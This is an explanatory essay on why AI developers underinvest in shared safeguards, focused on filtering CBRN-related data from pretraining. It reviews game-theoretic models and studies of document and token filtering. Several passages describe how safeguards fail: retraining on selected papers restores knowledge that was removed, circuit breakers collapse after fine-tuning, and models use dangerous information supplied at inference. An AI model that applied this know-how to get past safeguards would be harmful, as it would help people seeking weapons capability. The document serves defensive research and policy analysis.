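# Coordination among AI developers on costly safeguards, with the exclusion of dual-use data as the main example

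## Why companies forgo safeguards that would benefit them all

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a large AI model. The developer's software works through a very large body of data and adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, as it goes. Some of that data is dual-use, meaning text, sequences or measurements that serve legitimate research but could also help someone build a weapon. The weapons of most concern are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN). For example, a paper on how a virus escapes the immune system is useful to people who design vaccines, but also to someone trying to build a biological weapon. A company can find and remove such material before training, a practice referred to here as data exclusion and known to engineers as data filtering.

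Excluding dual-use data costs a company money and may make its model weaker in some sciences, while most of the benefit, a smaller chance that anyone uses an AI model to build a weapon, goes to other people. Each company may therefore keep the data, even though all of them would be better off if they all excluded it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) described situations like this as collective action problems and argued that they could lead AI companies to underinvest in safety. The companies that matter most here are frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest capability of the day. To cooperate in this sense, they only have to stop competing by cutting precautions, and can still compete over research and products.

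### Three safeguards and who pays for them

A developer that excludes dual-use data pays for the software and experts needed to find it, and its model may answer fewer legitimate questions in biology or chemistry. Potential victims of an attack benefit, wherever they live and whichever company's products they use. Other developers benefit too, because a disaster traced to one company's model would probably bring regulation and public anger on all of them. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, compares this kind of safety to a stable climate: nobody can be shut out of it, one person's benefit doesn't reduce another's, and markets may supply too little because the costs fall on whoever acts.

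Protecting model weights from theft differs from other safeguards because the weights are among the most valuable things a developer owns, which gives it a good private reason to protect them at least against ordinary criminals. A thief who copies the weights can retrain the model and run it without the developer's monitoring. To prevent this, the developer has to spend money on guards, hardware and security staff, and the added security slows its researchers. The coordination problem arises with protection against a determined state, which costs more than the company itself stands to lose.

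A developer that delays a finished model for two months of testing forgoes two months of revenue and may lose its lead. The public benefits if testing reveals a danger, but rivals get two months to catch up whatever the result. This makes delay the hardest of these safeguards for a company to adopt alone.

### Five developers and a temptation

Suppose there are five developers. Each gives up 60 units of value by excluding dual-use data, and its exclusion reduces risk by an amount worth 20 units to each of the five, itself included. The figures are invented and the units are arbitrary.

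| Other developers that exclude | Payoff from excluding | Payoff from not excluding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −40 | 0 |
| 1 | −20 | 20 |
| 2 | 0 | 40 |
| 3 | 20 | 60 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 |

A developer that excludes dual-use data alone gains 20 but pays 60, for a net loss of 40. If all five developers exclude it, each gains 100 and nets 40. A developer that quietly skips exclusion while the other four go through with it pays nothing and gains 80. Skipping beats excluding by 40 in every row of the table, so a company that considers only its own payoff will skip exclusion no matter what it expects the others to do. All five then end up with zero, though each could have had 40. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. The table leaves out everyone who is not an AI developer, and their loss may be far larger.

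Part of the cost may be customers lost to a rival with an unfiltered model. Suppose exclusion itself costs only 20, and each developer that excludes loses business worth 10 to each one that does not. A company that excludes alone still ends up 40 down. When all five exclude, though, none loses customers to the others and each nets 80. A lone defector now gets 120, so it still gains 40 by cheating, but the agreement is worth twice as much as before. Companies in this position have a selfish reason to ask for a rule that binds everyone. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, one of three economists behind a working paper on the race to build human-level AI, made this point about AI executives who call for regulation, in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. The economists' model also allows a bleaker case, in which companies keep racing after the expected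 value of winning has turned negative, because a catastrophe at a rival would hit them anyway.

The pressure to forgo safeguards comes partly from the fact that their benefits are shared and partly from fear of losing to a rival. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates these two causes for the choice of development speed, so its model is most relevant to delay. In the baseline, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and they run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe on the way. A common rule would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1 percent. The contest for commercial leadership explains about 65 percent of that gap in risk, or 44 percent if the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent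 from another group's scenario, so the exact shares deserve little weight. The qualitative result seems more robust: when a single company slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the safety that a common rule would bring. The Chicago model is somewhat more favorable to unilateral restraint, since one company's commitment to slow down leads competitors to slow down too, but that result depends heavily on the commitment being credible.

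### What a chance of detection changes

Promises do not alter the table. A developer that promises to exclude and then doesn't still collects 80, and outsiders cannot tell from a finished model with any ease what went into it. So suppose the five agree that a verifier, a party that checks claims about training, will inspect each prover, the developer that makes the claim. Suppose also that if the verifier catches anyone cheating, the whole agreement ends and everybody drops back to zero. A cheater whom the verifier catches with probability p then expects 80(1 − p). Compliance brings 40. Compliance pays when

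80(1 − p) < 40, that is, when p > 1/2.

The verifier needs to be right only somewhat more than half the time. This matters because it is hard to prove what a company left out of a training set.

False alarms raise the required probability of detection, p. If the verifier wrongly accuses an honest developer with probability f, p must exceed (1 + f)/2, so a 10 percent false-alarm rate requires detection above 55 percent. False alarms do more damage to the agreement itself, because with five honest members and a 10 percent false-alarm rate for each, the chance that nobody is wrongly accused is only about 59 percent.

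The calculation assumes one round, in which a cheater who is caught gets nothing. But developers train new models repeatedly, and a cheater keeps what it gained before anyone noticed. Suppose there is one training run a year and a company values next year's payoff at 90 percent of this year's. Complying indefinitely is then worth 40/(1 − 0.9) = 400. Cheating until caught is worth 80/(1 − 0.9(1 − p)), which falls below 400 once the yearly chance of detection, p, passes one in nine, so weak verification is enough to deter a patient company. But if a company values next year's payoff at only 60 percent of this year's, perhaps because it expects the race to be over soon, the required chance rises to two in three. Askell and colleagues observe, without the arithmetic, that repeated interaction usually makes cooperation easier and that very rapid AI progress would make a repeated game more like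 a single round.

The penalty is the weak part of this scheme. To punish one cheater, four honest companies must give up 40 each and start training on material they believe is dangerous. A cheater may doubt that they would do this. Fines, or the loss of a privilege that only the cheater enjoys, would be more credible threats.

### When the least protected model sets the benefit

The table's assumption that every additional exclusion helps by the same amount is probably wrong for weapons knowledge. A person who wants help with a pathogen can try all the available models and use whichever one gives the most help. If four developers exclude the data and a fifth does not, that person will use the fifth developer's model. Data exclusion is then a weakest-link safeguard, meaning that its benefit depends on the least protected model available.

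In a pure weakest-link case, exclusion still costs each of the same five developers 60, but it brings each of them 100 only if all five exclude. When all the others comply, a developer nets 40 by complying and 0 by dropping out, because dropping out removes the benefit for everyone. A lone defector no longer gets 80, so nobody gains by cheating on a working agreement.

The remaining obstacle is the fear of losing 60 if any of the other four companies fails to comply. If a company puts the chance that all four comply at q, it expects 100q − 60 from joining, which is positive only when q exceeds 0.6. If the four decide independently, the company has to put each one's chance of complying at about 88 percent, since 0.88 to the fourth power is roughly 0.6. If it puts each chance at 80 percent, the chance that all four comply is only 41 percent, and the company stays out. With ten developers, the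 required chance for each of the other nine rises to about 94 percent.

Game theorists call this an assurance problem, or a Stag Hunt, after a story in which hunters must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. It has two stable outcomes, one in which every company adopts the safeguard and one in which none does. Each company would prefer the first if it could be sure the others would take part. Some executives describe their position this way. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes a conversation at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, and added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In the paper's model, a company facing low risk keeps going whatever its rival does.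 Once the risk is high relative to the profit from going further, the company prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops.

Verification therefore helps in both games, for different reasons. It reduces the gain from cheating where companies are tempted to cheat, and it supplies evidence where they only lack assurance about each other. Even a mediocre check can help a surprising amount. Take the company that trusts each of the four others at 80 percent. Suppose an audit catches half of all cheats, never accuses a compliant company, and reports before the company commits. If all four others pass, its trust in each rises to about 89 percent and the chance that all four comply rises to 62 percent, which makes joining the better choice. Honest developers in this position would want an auditor to inspect them, because they gain from being believed.

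However, Fudenberg and Koh show that when companies can stop at different times, faster news about a rival's stop also means that a company loses less by waiting to see whether the rival stops first. When trust is moderate, somewhat better monitoring can therefore make an agreement to stop early unworkable, and only much better monitoring restores it. An agreement to exclude dual-use data could avoid some of this problem by setting a common start date, so that no company can wait for another to go first.

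Companies outside an agreement are the larger difficulty. An agreement among five companies does not bind a sixth, and an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain, stays available even if its developer later changes its mind. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, used the argument about outsiders against any American pause: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Similar reasoning already affects release decisions. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) describes how the startup Thinking Machines tested its open-weight model Inkling before release. The company trained variants to comply with harmful requests and found that they gave no new help on CBRN and cyber tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. This test is reasonable for one company, but if every company applies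 it, the least protected model on the market becomes the standard for the next one. Thinking Machines is also interested in filtering out CBRN knowledge in pretraining, if it can do so without damaging general ability.

The problem is less severe than the pure weakest-link case implies. An unprotected model that is two years behind may give much less help than a current one, so exclusion by the leading developers can still delay the danger. Most real situations probably lie between the two games, where each exclusion brings some benefit and the last one brings much more.

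### Five levers on cooperation

Askell and colleagues give a general condition that covers both games. Let p now stand for the chance that the other side cooperates. Write a for the payoff when both cooperate, b for cooperating alone, c for defecting against a cooperator, and d for the payoff when both defect. Cooperation is rational when

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d.

They use this inequality to identify five factors that make cooperation more likely: high trust (a larger p), a large shared upside (a), low exposure for a company that cooperates alone (a less harmful b), little advantage from cheating (a smaller c), and a large shared downside if everyone defects (a worse d).

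If one treats the other four developers as a single party that complies with probability p, a company in the first game gains from complying only if 80p − 40 > 80p, which is never true. More trust therefore doesn't help unless the payoffs change. In the weakest-link game, the condition is 100p − 60 > 0, so trust above 0.6 is enough. Companies that hold meetings and publish principles are trying to raise p, which can work if their problem is one of assurance, as in the weakest-link game, but wastes their time if it is one of temptation, as in the first.

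OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary for general readers, gives examples from other industries. Electronics manufacturers had to give up lead solder to sell in the European Union, so a competitor that kept using it elsewhere did them little harm (low exposure). A manufacturer that departs from the USB standard gains no advantage, because its connectors don't fit other companies' devices. After the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979, nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants, because another accident anywhere would have hurt them all. AI developers clearly share this last condition, but the USB case has no parallel among them, because a model trained on dual-use data still works well.

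However, Askell and colleagues note that observers rate INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, well above Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's self-regulation programme. They suggest INPO may do better because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose sanctions. They also admit that their two options are too simple, since companies can cooperate by degrees. When an agreement is vague, nobody can say who has broken it. Such vagueness is a bigger problem for data exclusion than for most safeguards, because experts will disagree about which virology papers to exclude.

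### Racing, secrecy and warnings that rivals distrust

In the examples so far, a company loses a fixed amount by adopting a safeguard. In a race, the loss depends on how close the competitors are and on how much a company can gain by taking risks. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built an early model of this in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, and its project ends in disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

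When none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e, where e is the enmity between teams. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(e·n), or at full safety if that number exceeds 1. If µ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half and face a 50 percent chance of disaster, while five teams choose one fifth and face an 80 percent chance. If enmity is halved, two teams take every precaution, but five still face a 60 percent risk.

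A high µ means that skill decides the race and that skimping on precautions gains little. The model therefore predicts little competitive pressure against excluding dual-use data if exclusion hardly affects an AI system's general ability, and strong pressure if it greatly reduces that ability. The argument depends on measurements of how much ability exclusion removes.

Information about capabilities can make disaster more likely. With two teams and µ and e at 1, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds when the teams learn their own capabilities, and it is just as high when they learn each other's. A team that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to take fewer precautions. This mostly doesn't count against verification, because a verifier of data exclusion needs to report on precautions rather than capability. But it does suggest that an inspection should reveal as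 little as possible about how good a company's models are. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes research on hardware that would let companies prove they are honouring commitments without exposing proprietary information.

Secrecy about capability also has a drawback when companies can react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady pace. Both race when risk is low and hold back when it is high. At intermediate risk, either outcome can sustain itself, as in the Stag Hunt. If each company can hide its internal progress until it deploys a model, restraint becomes harder to sustain, because a company that breaks away can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The teams in the 2013 model choose once and cannot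 respond, which probably explains much of the disagreement. The later model is the better guide to an agreement that covers several generations of AI models.

Companies also have to agree that there is a danger. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, from 2026, describes two AI companies, each with a private system that warns of risks. Each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Both set their threshold for action too high because they fear losing their place in the race, so even a compelling warning fails to produce joint action. A company that discloses selectively to make a warning look more severe also damages trust in shared evidence, since its rival may suspect an attempt to slow it down. In the model, warnings are most credible when the recipient is close to verifying the evidence for itself. If one developer finds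 that its model gives real help with a pathogen, convincing a rival would mean sharing details that neither should circulate.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a visible accident would lead companies to raise their estimate of the danger but would not reduce the pressure to move first, at least in a race where the winner takes nearly everything. The pressure would remain unless the accident led governments to change the payoffs, for instance by making developers liable for harm.

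### Whether the market already rewards safety

One objection to the whole argument is that companies in other industries take precautions without any pact among competitors, because customers avoid dangerous products, courts award damages, and a bad reputation lasts for years. Drug companies also race to market, yet they do not all abandon testing. In the first game, an expected penalty above 40 for skipping exclusion would make exclusion worthwhile for each company on its own, so no agreement would be necessary.

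The objection describes a real mechanism, and for some safeguards the facts support it. A company whose weights leak loses its own property, and business customers do ask about security. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) grants that there may be some profit motive for safe AI, but holds that competition can distort the balance of costs and benefits. Askell and colleagues respond to the comparison with drugs by arguing that the pharmaceutical industry has high minimum safety standards because regulators, courts and buyers have, over time, penalized companies for their failures. They wrote in 2019, when hardly any regulation was aimed at AI, so that part of their case is dated. Their other points still hold up well. Buyers cannot judge how risky a complex model is, much of the harm falls on people who never bought it, and the worst harms may exceed anything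 a company or its insurer could pay.

These points apply especially strongly to data exclusion. The victims of a biological attack are not the developer's customers, and some customers, such as vaccine laboratories, may even prefer the unfiltered model. After an attack, a court would have to decide how much the attacker learned from a particular model and how much from textbooks, other models or their own training. And a company can lose no more than it owns, so a harm ten times its total value affects its decisions no more than one that would just bankrupt it.

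Two assumptions behind the pessimistic case may be wrong. The first is that being first brings a large advantage. Askell and colleagues concede that it may not in AI, since late entrants in many markets have done better by learning from the leader's mistakes. A company that gains little from speed has less reason to skimp on safeguards. The second is that companies care only about profit, which Askell and colleagues find implausible. The people who run and staff them may exclude dangerous data because they don't want to contribute to an attack. In the example, a developer values its own contribution to safety at only 20, but one that valued it at more than 60 would exclude the data whatever its rivals did.

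## Removing weapons-related text from language-model training

The pressure on companies to skip data exclusion depends largely on how much ability their models would lose. Researchers have measured this loss in language models of up to about seven billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models. At that size, a model can lose much of its knowledge of dual-use biology and still do about as well on general tests. It is less clear whether the same holds for a frontier model, or whether removing the knowledge would stop someone determined to get it. Anthropic filtered some of the data for at least one of its models, and later decided to rely on other safeguards.

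### How a filter works

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe a filter for dual-use text in unusual detail in *Deep Ignorance*. They worked at the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They started with 24,453 scientific papers that experts had selected as containing "proxy" knowledge about biological threats, meaning facts that are fairly harmless in themselves but close to what a weapon builder would need. They used another 66,360 papers on general biology for contrast.

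The filter begins with a keyword screen. A language model processed 15,231 of the selected papers and extracted scientific terms that rarely occur in ordinary text. After a second check, 6,178 terms remained. Simple software then searches every training document for these terms. About 91 percent of documents contain fewer than two of them and pass without further checks. In a test, the screen caught 98 percent of the proxy documents, but it also flags many harmless ones because the list includes terms such as "coronaviruses", "interferon response" and "firefly luciferase", an enzyme that biologists use as a glowing marker in many kinds of experiments. When the test set included ordinary web documents, 56 percent of what the screen flagged was harmless.

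The flagged documents then go to a classifier, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled examples to estimate the probability that a document contains proxy knowledge. The developer sets the threshold for removal. O'Brien and colleagues mostly used a very strict setting, which removes any document with an estimated probability of at least 1 percent. At a threshold of 50 percent, the filter removed only 0.94 percent of pretraining documents, or about one in nine of the 8.42 percent that the keyword screen had flagged.

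Filtering shrinks the training set, mostly by removing biology text. O'Brien and colleagues replaced the deleted documents with ones that the keyword screen had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the amount of scientific text about the same. They also trained the filtered models for slightly more than one pass through the remaining data, so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

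The whole filtering process added at most 0.83 percent to the computation needed to train the model. About 70 percent of that went into labelling examples and training the classifier, which a developer needs to do only once. The rest went into running the filter, which depends on the amount of text and not on the size of the model being trained. For a model with a hundred times as many parameters and the same data, running the filter would take a hundredth of the share. Computing costs therefore can't explain why a company would hesitate to filter. Skilled labour costs more, but not much by the industry's standards. The experts who built the set of selected papers and the matching exam questions, which cover cybersecurity and chemistry as well as biology, reported spending over $200,000.

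### What the filtered models no longer know

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, identical except for their training data, and tested them on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice exam on weapons-related biology. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46 percent on this exam, while random guessing should score 25 percent. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer without seeing the question, which left 868. They also ran a harder version with 1,076 questions, which presents each answer separately and counts the one to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice.

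| Filter | Documents removed, main stage / final stage | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 0 | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Keyword screen throughout | 8.4% / 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Keyword screen, with classifier added in the final stage | 8.4% / 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

When each answer is scored separately, the filtered models do about as well as chance. On ordinary multiple choice they still score 34 or 35 percent, probably in part because they can rule out implausible options. Scores on MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects, hardly changed when the classifier restored harmless documents in the final stage, and fell by 1.7 points when it didn't.

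These figures are encouraging, but they leave out the loss that matters most to some customers. O'Brien and colleagues used high-school and college questions to test whether the models still knew legitimate biology, and excluded virology and medical genetics because these overlapped too much with the weapons exam. That was reasonable for their purpose, but they therefore did not count lost knowledge of virology, which would matter to a vaccine laboratory. The models were also weak to begin with, scoring 45 percent on MMLU, so they had little advanced science to lose.

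Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar experiment at Anthropic, covering chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons as well as biological ones. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of examples in each. They reported that filtering cut performance on weapons questions by 33 percent. In raw terms, accuracy fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. The larger figure comes from counting only the part of the score above the 25 percent that guessing would give:

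1 − (30.8 − 25)/(33.7 − 25) = 1 − 5.8/8.7 = 0.33.

Counting only the score above chance is sensible, because a model can reach chance by guessing. But the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, so there was little knowledge to remove, and small errors matter. Each score has a margin of 0.4 points. If these are independent standard errors, the 33 percent reduction has a margin of about 6 points. On the same scale, the better filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 50 percent of the above-chance score on multiple choice and 84 percent when the answers were scored separately. The models and questions in the two studies differ too much to say which filter worked better. But the comparison shows that the test format can substantially change the apparent effect, so an agreement that set a target such as "a 50 percent reduction" would have to name the test.

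Anthropic's researchers found no significant loss in general knowledge, code or prose at the filter setting they chose, though the mathematics results were noisy. A more aggressive filter reduced performance mainly in chemistry and biology.

Chen and colleagues also compared six ways of detecting harmful text. The best was a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions about what counts as harmful. It scored 0.96 on a scale that combines missed documents and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. A much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. Running the large model on everything was too expensive, so the researchers tried using it to recheck documents that the small one had flagged. Filtering with this combination slightly increased the trained model's weapons knowledge instead of reducing it. The researchers suspect that real training data differed too much from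 the test documents, which were synthetic and written by Claude itself. A high score on a synthetic test is therefore poor evidence to an outside evaluator that a filter works.

Filtering also seems to remove facts more effectively than attitudes. Other groups that removed toxic text from training data found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into toxic behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on any particular fact. If they are right, an exclusion agreement should cover technical knowledge, and developers should use other methods to address harmful behaviour.

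### Removing words instead of documents

A filter that can only keep or delete whole documents wastes a lot of text. If a long article on farming contains two sentences about a dangerous pathogen, the developer has to delete the whole article or keep those sentences. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried filtering single tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, while preserving knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. A classifier marked each medical token. In one version, the model could read the marked tokens but did not learn to predict them, and in the other, a placeholder replaced them.

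Only about 23 percent of documents in the study's data contained no medical tokens. The document filter flagged 18 percent of documents, and about half of the tokens in those were not medical. It therefore removed a lot of non-medical text and left many medical passages in place. Removing individual tokens instead reduced medical knowledge by the same amount, with less damage to knowledge of biology.

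Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters to see how the effect of filtering changes with size. They compared how much computation filtered and unfiltered models need to predict medical text equally well. To match the largest filtered models, an unfiltered model would need about one thirtieth of their computation if documents had been filtered, and less than one seven-thousandth if tokens had been removed. Both gaps widened as the models grew. On two medical exams, the largest filtered models scored close to chance.

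At a factor of 7,000, a filtered frontier model trained with 10²⁶ operations, a round figure for a large model, would contain about as much knowledge of the excluded subject as an unfiltered model trained with 1.4 × 10²² operations. That is less than half of what O'Brien and colleagues used for each of their small models. At a factor of 30, the equivalent is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a hundred times what they used per model, and the filtered model would probably still contain a great deal of knowledge of the subject. Both factors would be larger at this scale if the trend continued, but nobody has published a test at anything close to it.

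The trend could also reverse. Rathi and Radford warn of U-shaped scaling, in which very capable models learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses, or from a handful found with a search tool. The filter may miss many documents. If a training set contains a million relevant documents and the filter catches 98 percent, 20,000 remain, close to the 24,453 papers that O'Brien and colleagues started with.

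When Rathi and Radford deliberately added labelling errors to a good classifier, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but the model then loses some of its other abilities. A filter that started 40 percent of the way through training was also about ten times less effective than one that ran from the start. A company therefore could not comply with an exclusion agreement by cleaning only the last stage of training, which is the cheapest to clean.

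### Why open-weight models need it most

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, block suspicious requests, close accounts and fix known weaknesses. None of this is possible once people have downloaded an open-weight model. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by only six to twelve months, so a capability that is well guarded in a closed model today may soon be available in an open-weight model without those protections.

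Training a model to refuse dangerous questions offers little protection, because the knowledge is still in the weights and a little retraining makes it accessible again. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering training data with circuit breaking, a more thorough technique than refusal training that scrambles a model's internal processing when a forbidden subject comes up. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working after retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text, which someone might do without bad intent. The same retraining did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of weapons-related biology.

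A deliberate attacker would use better material, so the researchers retrained the models on the selected biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account for general readers, reports that every model improved, but the filtered ones stayed noticeably below the unfiltered one. The circuit-broken model returned to the unfiltered model's level after a little retraining. The test conditions favoured the attacker, since the exam questions came from the same collection of papers.

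This is a good result for tamper resistance, the amount of further training needed to restore a capability that a safeguard removed. The barrier is still modest in absolute terms, because the whole attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which almost anyone could afford to rent. O'Brien and colleagues concede this but hope that the difficulty of assembling the data will hinder attackers, who have to know which papers to collect and, for truly dangerous material, may need an expert to write some of it. They also say that the relationship between the effort spent on such a collection and its effect is not well understood. EleutherAI claims only resistance, not robustness, and hopes that it will be enough against people who lack good data, a group that would not include a government weapons programme.

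O'Brien and colleagues found that document filtering improved on earlier methods by more than a factor of ten, but other measurements show a smaller advantage. Rathi and Radford retrained their 1.8-billion-parameter models until each predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model did. The model with tokens removed needed 13 times as much data to reach that point as a model treated with a leading "unlearning" method, which tries to erase knowledge after training. The model with documents removed needed only 1.5 times as much. The two teams used different baselines and endpoints, so their figures don't contradict each other, but the factor of ten should not be treated as a general property of document filtering.

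More fundamentally, filtering can't stop a model from using information it is given after training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote a 1,000-question exam from the abstracts of biology papers. When given the relevant abstract, the filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences worked once the attacker also retrained the model. The researchers reply that a person who can find the right paper needs a model much less. This is convincing for a small model that answers one question at a time, but less so for a system that can search for hours, read hundreds of papers and work out which ones matter, because finding and combining the material is then a large part of the help.

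The researchers also tried to teach their models false biology by training them on papers that Claude had rewritten to include errors. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often increased the models' scores on the weapons exam.

### Why Anthropic chose other safeguards

Anthropic is the most informative case of a frontier developer that tried exclusion, because one of its employees has publicly explained why the company doesn't rely on it. Anthropic filtered some CBRN material from the training data of Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, reportedly to keep the model's weapons-related ability below the level at which company policy requires stronger protections. But Anthropic announced that it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or make CBRN weapons, and it switched on the stronger protections as a precaution.

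Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, later set out the reasoning in a post on X. He granted the main attraction of filtering, which is that a model without the knowledge can't give it away, even if someone tricks it or steals the weights. He then gave three reasons against relying on it for chemical and biological weapons:

- Removing only text directly about such weapons had relatively small effects on what the models could do.
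- Removing more gave mixed results, and making it work would probably have meant excluding a very broad range of biology and chemistry. The models would then be much less useful to scientists, and Anthropic was not sure that the lower risk was worth it.
- Models increasingly look things up instead of relying on what they learned in training. Anthropic tried filtering that material too, but did not find the result reassuring enough.

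Anthropic relies instead on classifiers that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous exchanges. The company can update these classifiers in response to a new jailbreak without training a new model. Anthropic describes them in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, where it acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

A co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, writing in a personal capacity, welcomed the post but found it hard to learn much from. Wei gave no numbers and did not say how much legitimate knowledge the models lost for each reduction in dangerous ability, whether the filter was a simple keyword list or something better, or whether the tests were exam questions or practical tasks designed by experts. It was also unclear whether Anthropic had run all of these experiments or had extrapolated from simpler ones. The co-author also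 asked whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects, which had prevented most of the damage to knowledge of ordinary biology in the team's own work.

These are fair questions, and Anthropic could answer most of them without revealing anything dangerous. But the two positions may be easier to reconcile than they look, because the filters removed different material. Wei's narrow filter removed text about weapons, while the filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed text about dual-use biology, which took out more than 8 percent of all pretraining documents. If a model's ability to help with a weapon comes mainly from ordinary advanced virology and chemistry, the narrow filter will do little to reduce it, and the broad one will work but make the model less useful to virologists. College-level exams would not detect that loss. In that case, the disagreement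 is mostly about how much expert-level science a general-purpose model needs, which no published experiment has measured.

The point about tools is harder to answer for a closed model, because the company may need a monitor anyway to stop the model from looking up dangerous material. A perfect monitor would make filtering unnecessary, but if the monitor is imperfect, filtering adds a second imperfect defence that an attacker has to get past. Rathi and Radford add that a model without the knowledge would have to reason about the subject at length before it could help, which would give a monitor much more text in which to detect the problem. This seems plausible, though they did not test it. The argument that monitoring makes filtering unnecessary fails for an open-weight model, because its developer has no monitor to fall back on.

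### One model for the public and another for vetted scientists

In reply, the co-author proposed a way around the trade-off. A developer would pretrain a model on filtered data and then copy it. The public would get the original, which would serve more than 99 percent of users and have scientific knowledge up to perhaps the first year of a doctorate. The developer would continue training the copy on the excluded material and offer it only to people, such as biologists, who register in advance and pass a check. Rathi and Radford independently suggest much the same division for closed models.

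Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because each filtered version needs its own training run, which would be prohibitively expensive at the frontier. This objection applies to training two models from scratch, but much less to copying the filtered model late in training and training the copy on the removed documents. If those documents make up less than a tenth of the data and are of average length, one pass through them adds less than a tenth to the cost of pretraining. The developer would also have to repeat the later stages of training and the safety tests. It is an open question whether knowledge added at the end works as well as knowledge learned along the way. Rathi and Radford expect that a developer could restore the removed knowledge fairly efficiently, while an attacker would still find it expensive. This probably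 depends on the developer having the excluded data ready and the attacker having to find it.

Anthropic and the research company AE Studio have tested an alternative called GRAM, which needs only one training run. They add groups of artificial neurons to the model, one for each dangerous subject. When the model trains on a virology text, only the virology group changes. The developer can later delete that group, which removes most of the model's knowledge of the subject. With four subjects, one run gives 16 versions of the model. In tests on models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a group worked about as well as filtering, and the resulting models were about as resistant to retraining on a small amount of malicious data. These results are preliminary, because the researchers measured how well the models predict text, not whether they can do real tasks. Anthropic has not used GRAM in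 any of its Claude models and is not sure it ever will.

A cheaper version of the same idea relies on the main weakness of filtering, which is that a filtered model can still use information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could give trusted users access to a separate library of dual-use papers and withhold it from everyone else. A vaccine researcher would then get most of the help a second model would provide.

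All of these arrangements require someone to decide who counts as a legitimate scientist, and they make the full model an obvious target for thieves. They also affect how companies should word an agreement. A promise never to train on dual-use data would forbid the second model and GRAM, while a promise to keep the knowledge out of publicly available models would allow both. The promise about public models is harder to check by looking at training data alone.

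### What developers disclose

According to the model card for gpt-oss, the open-weight models OpenAI released in August 2025, the company filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity. It did this by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o, an earlier closed model, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025).

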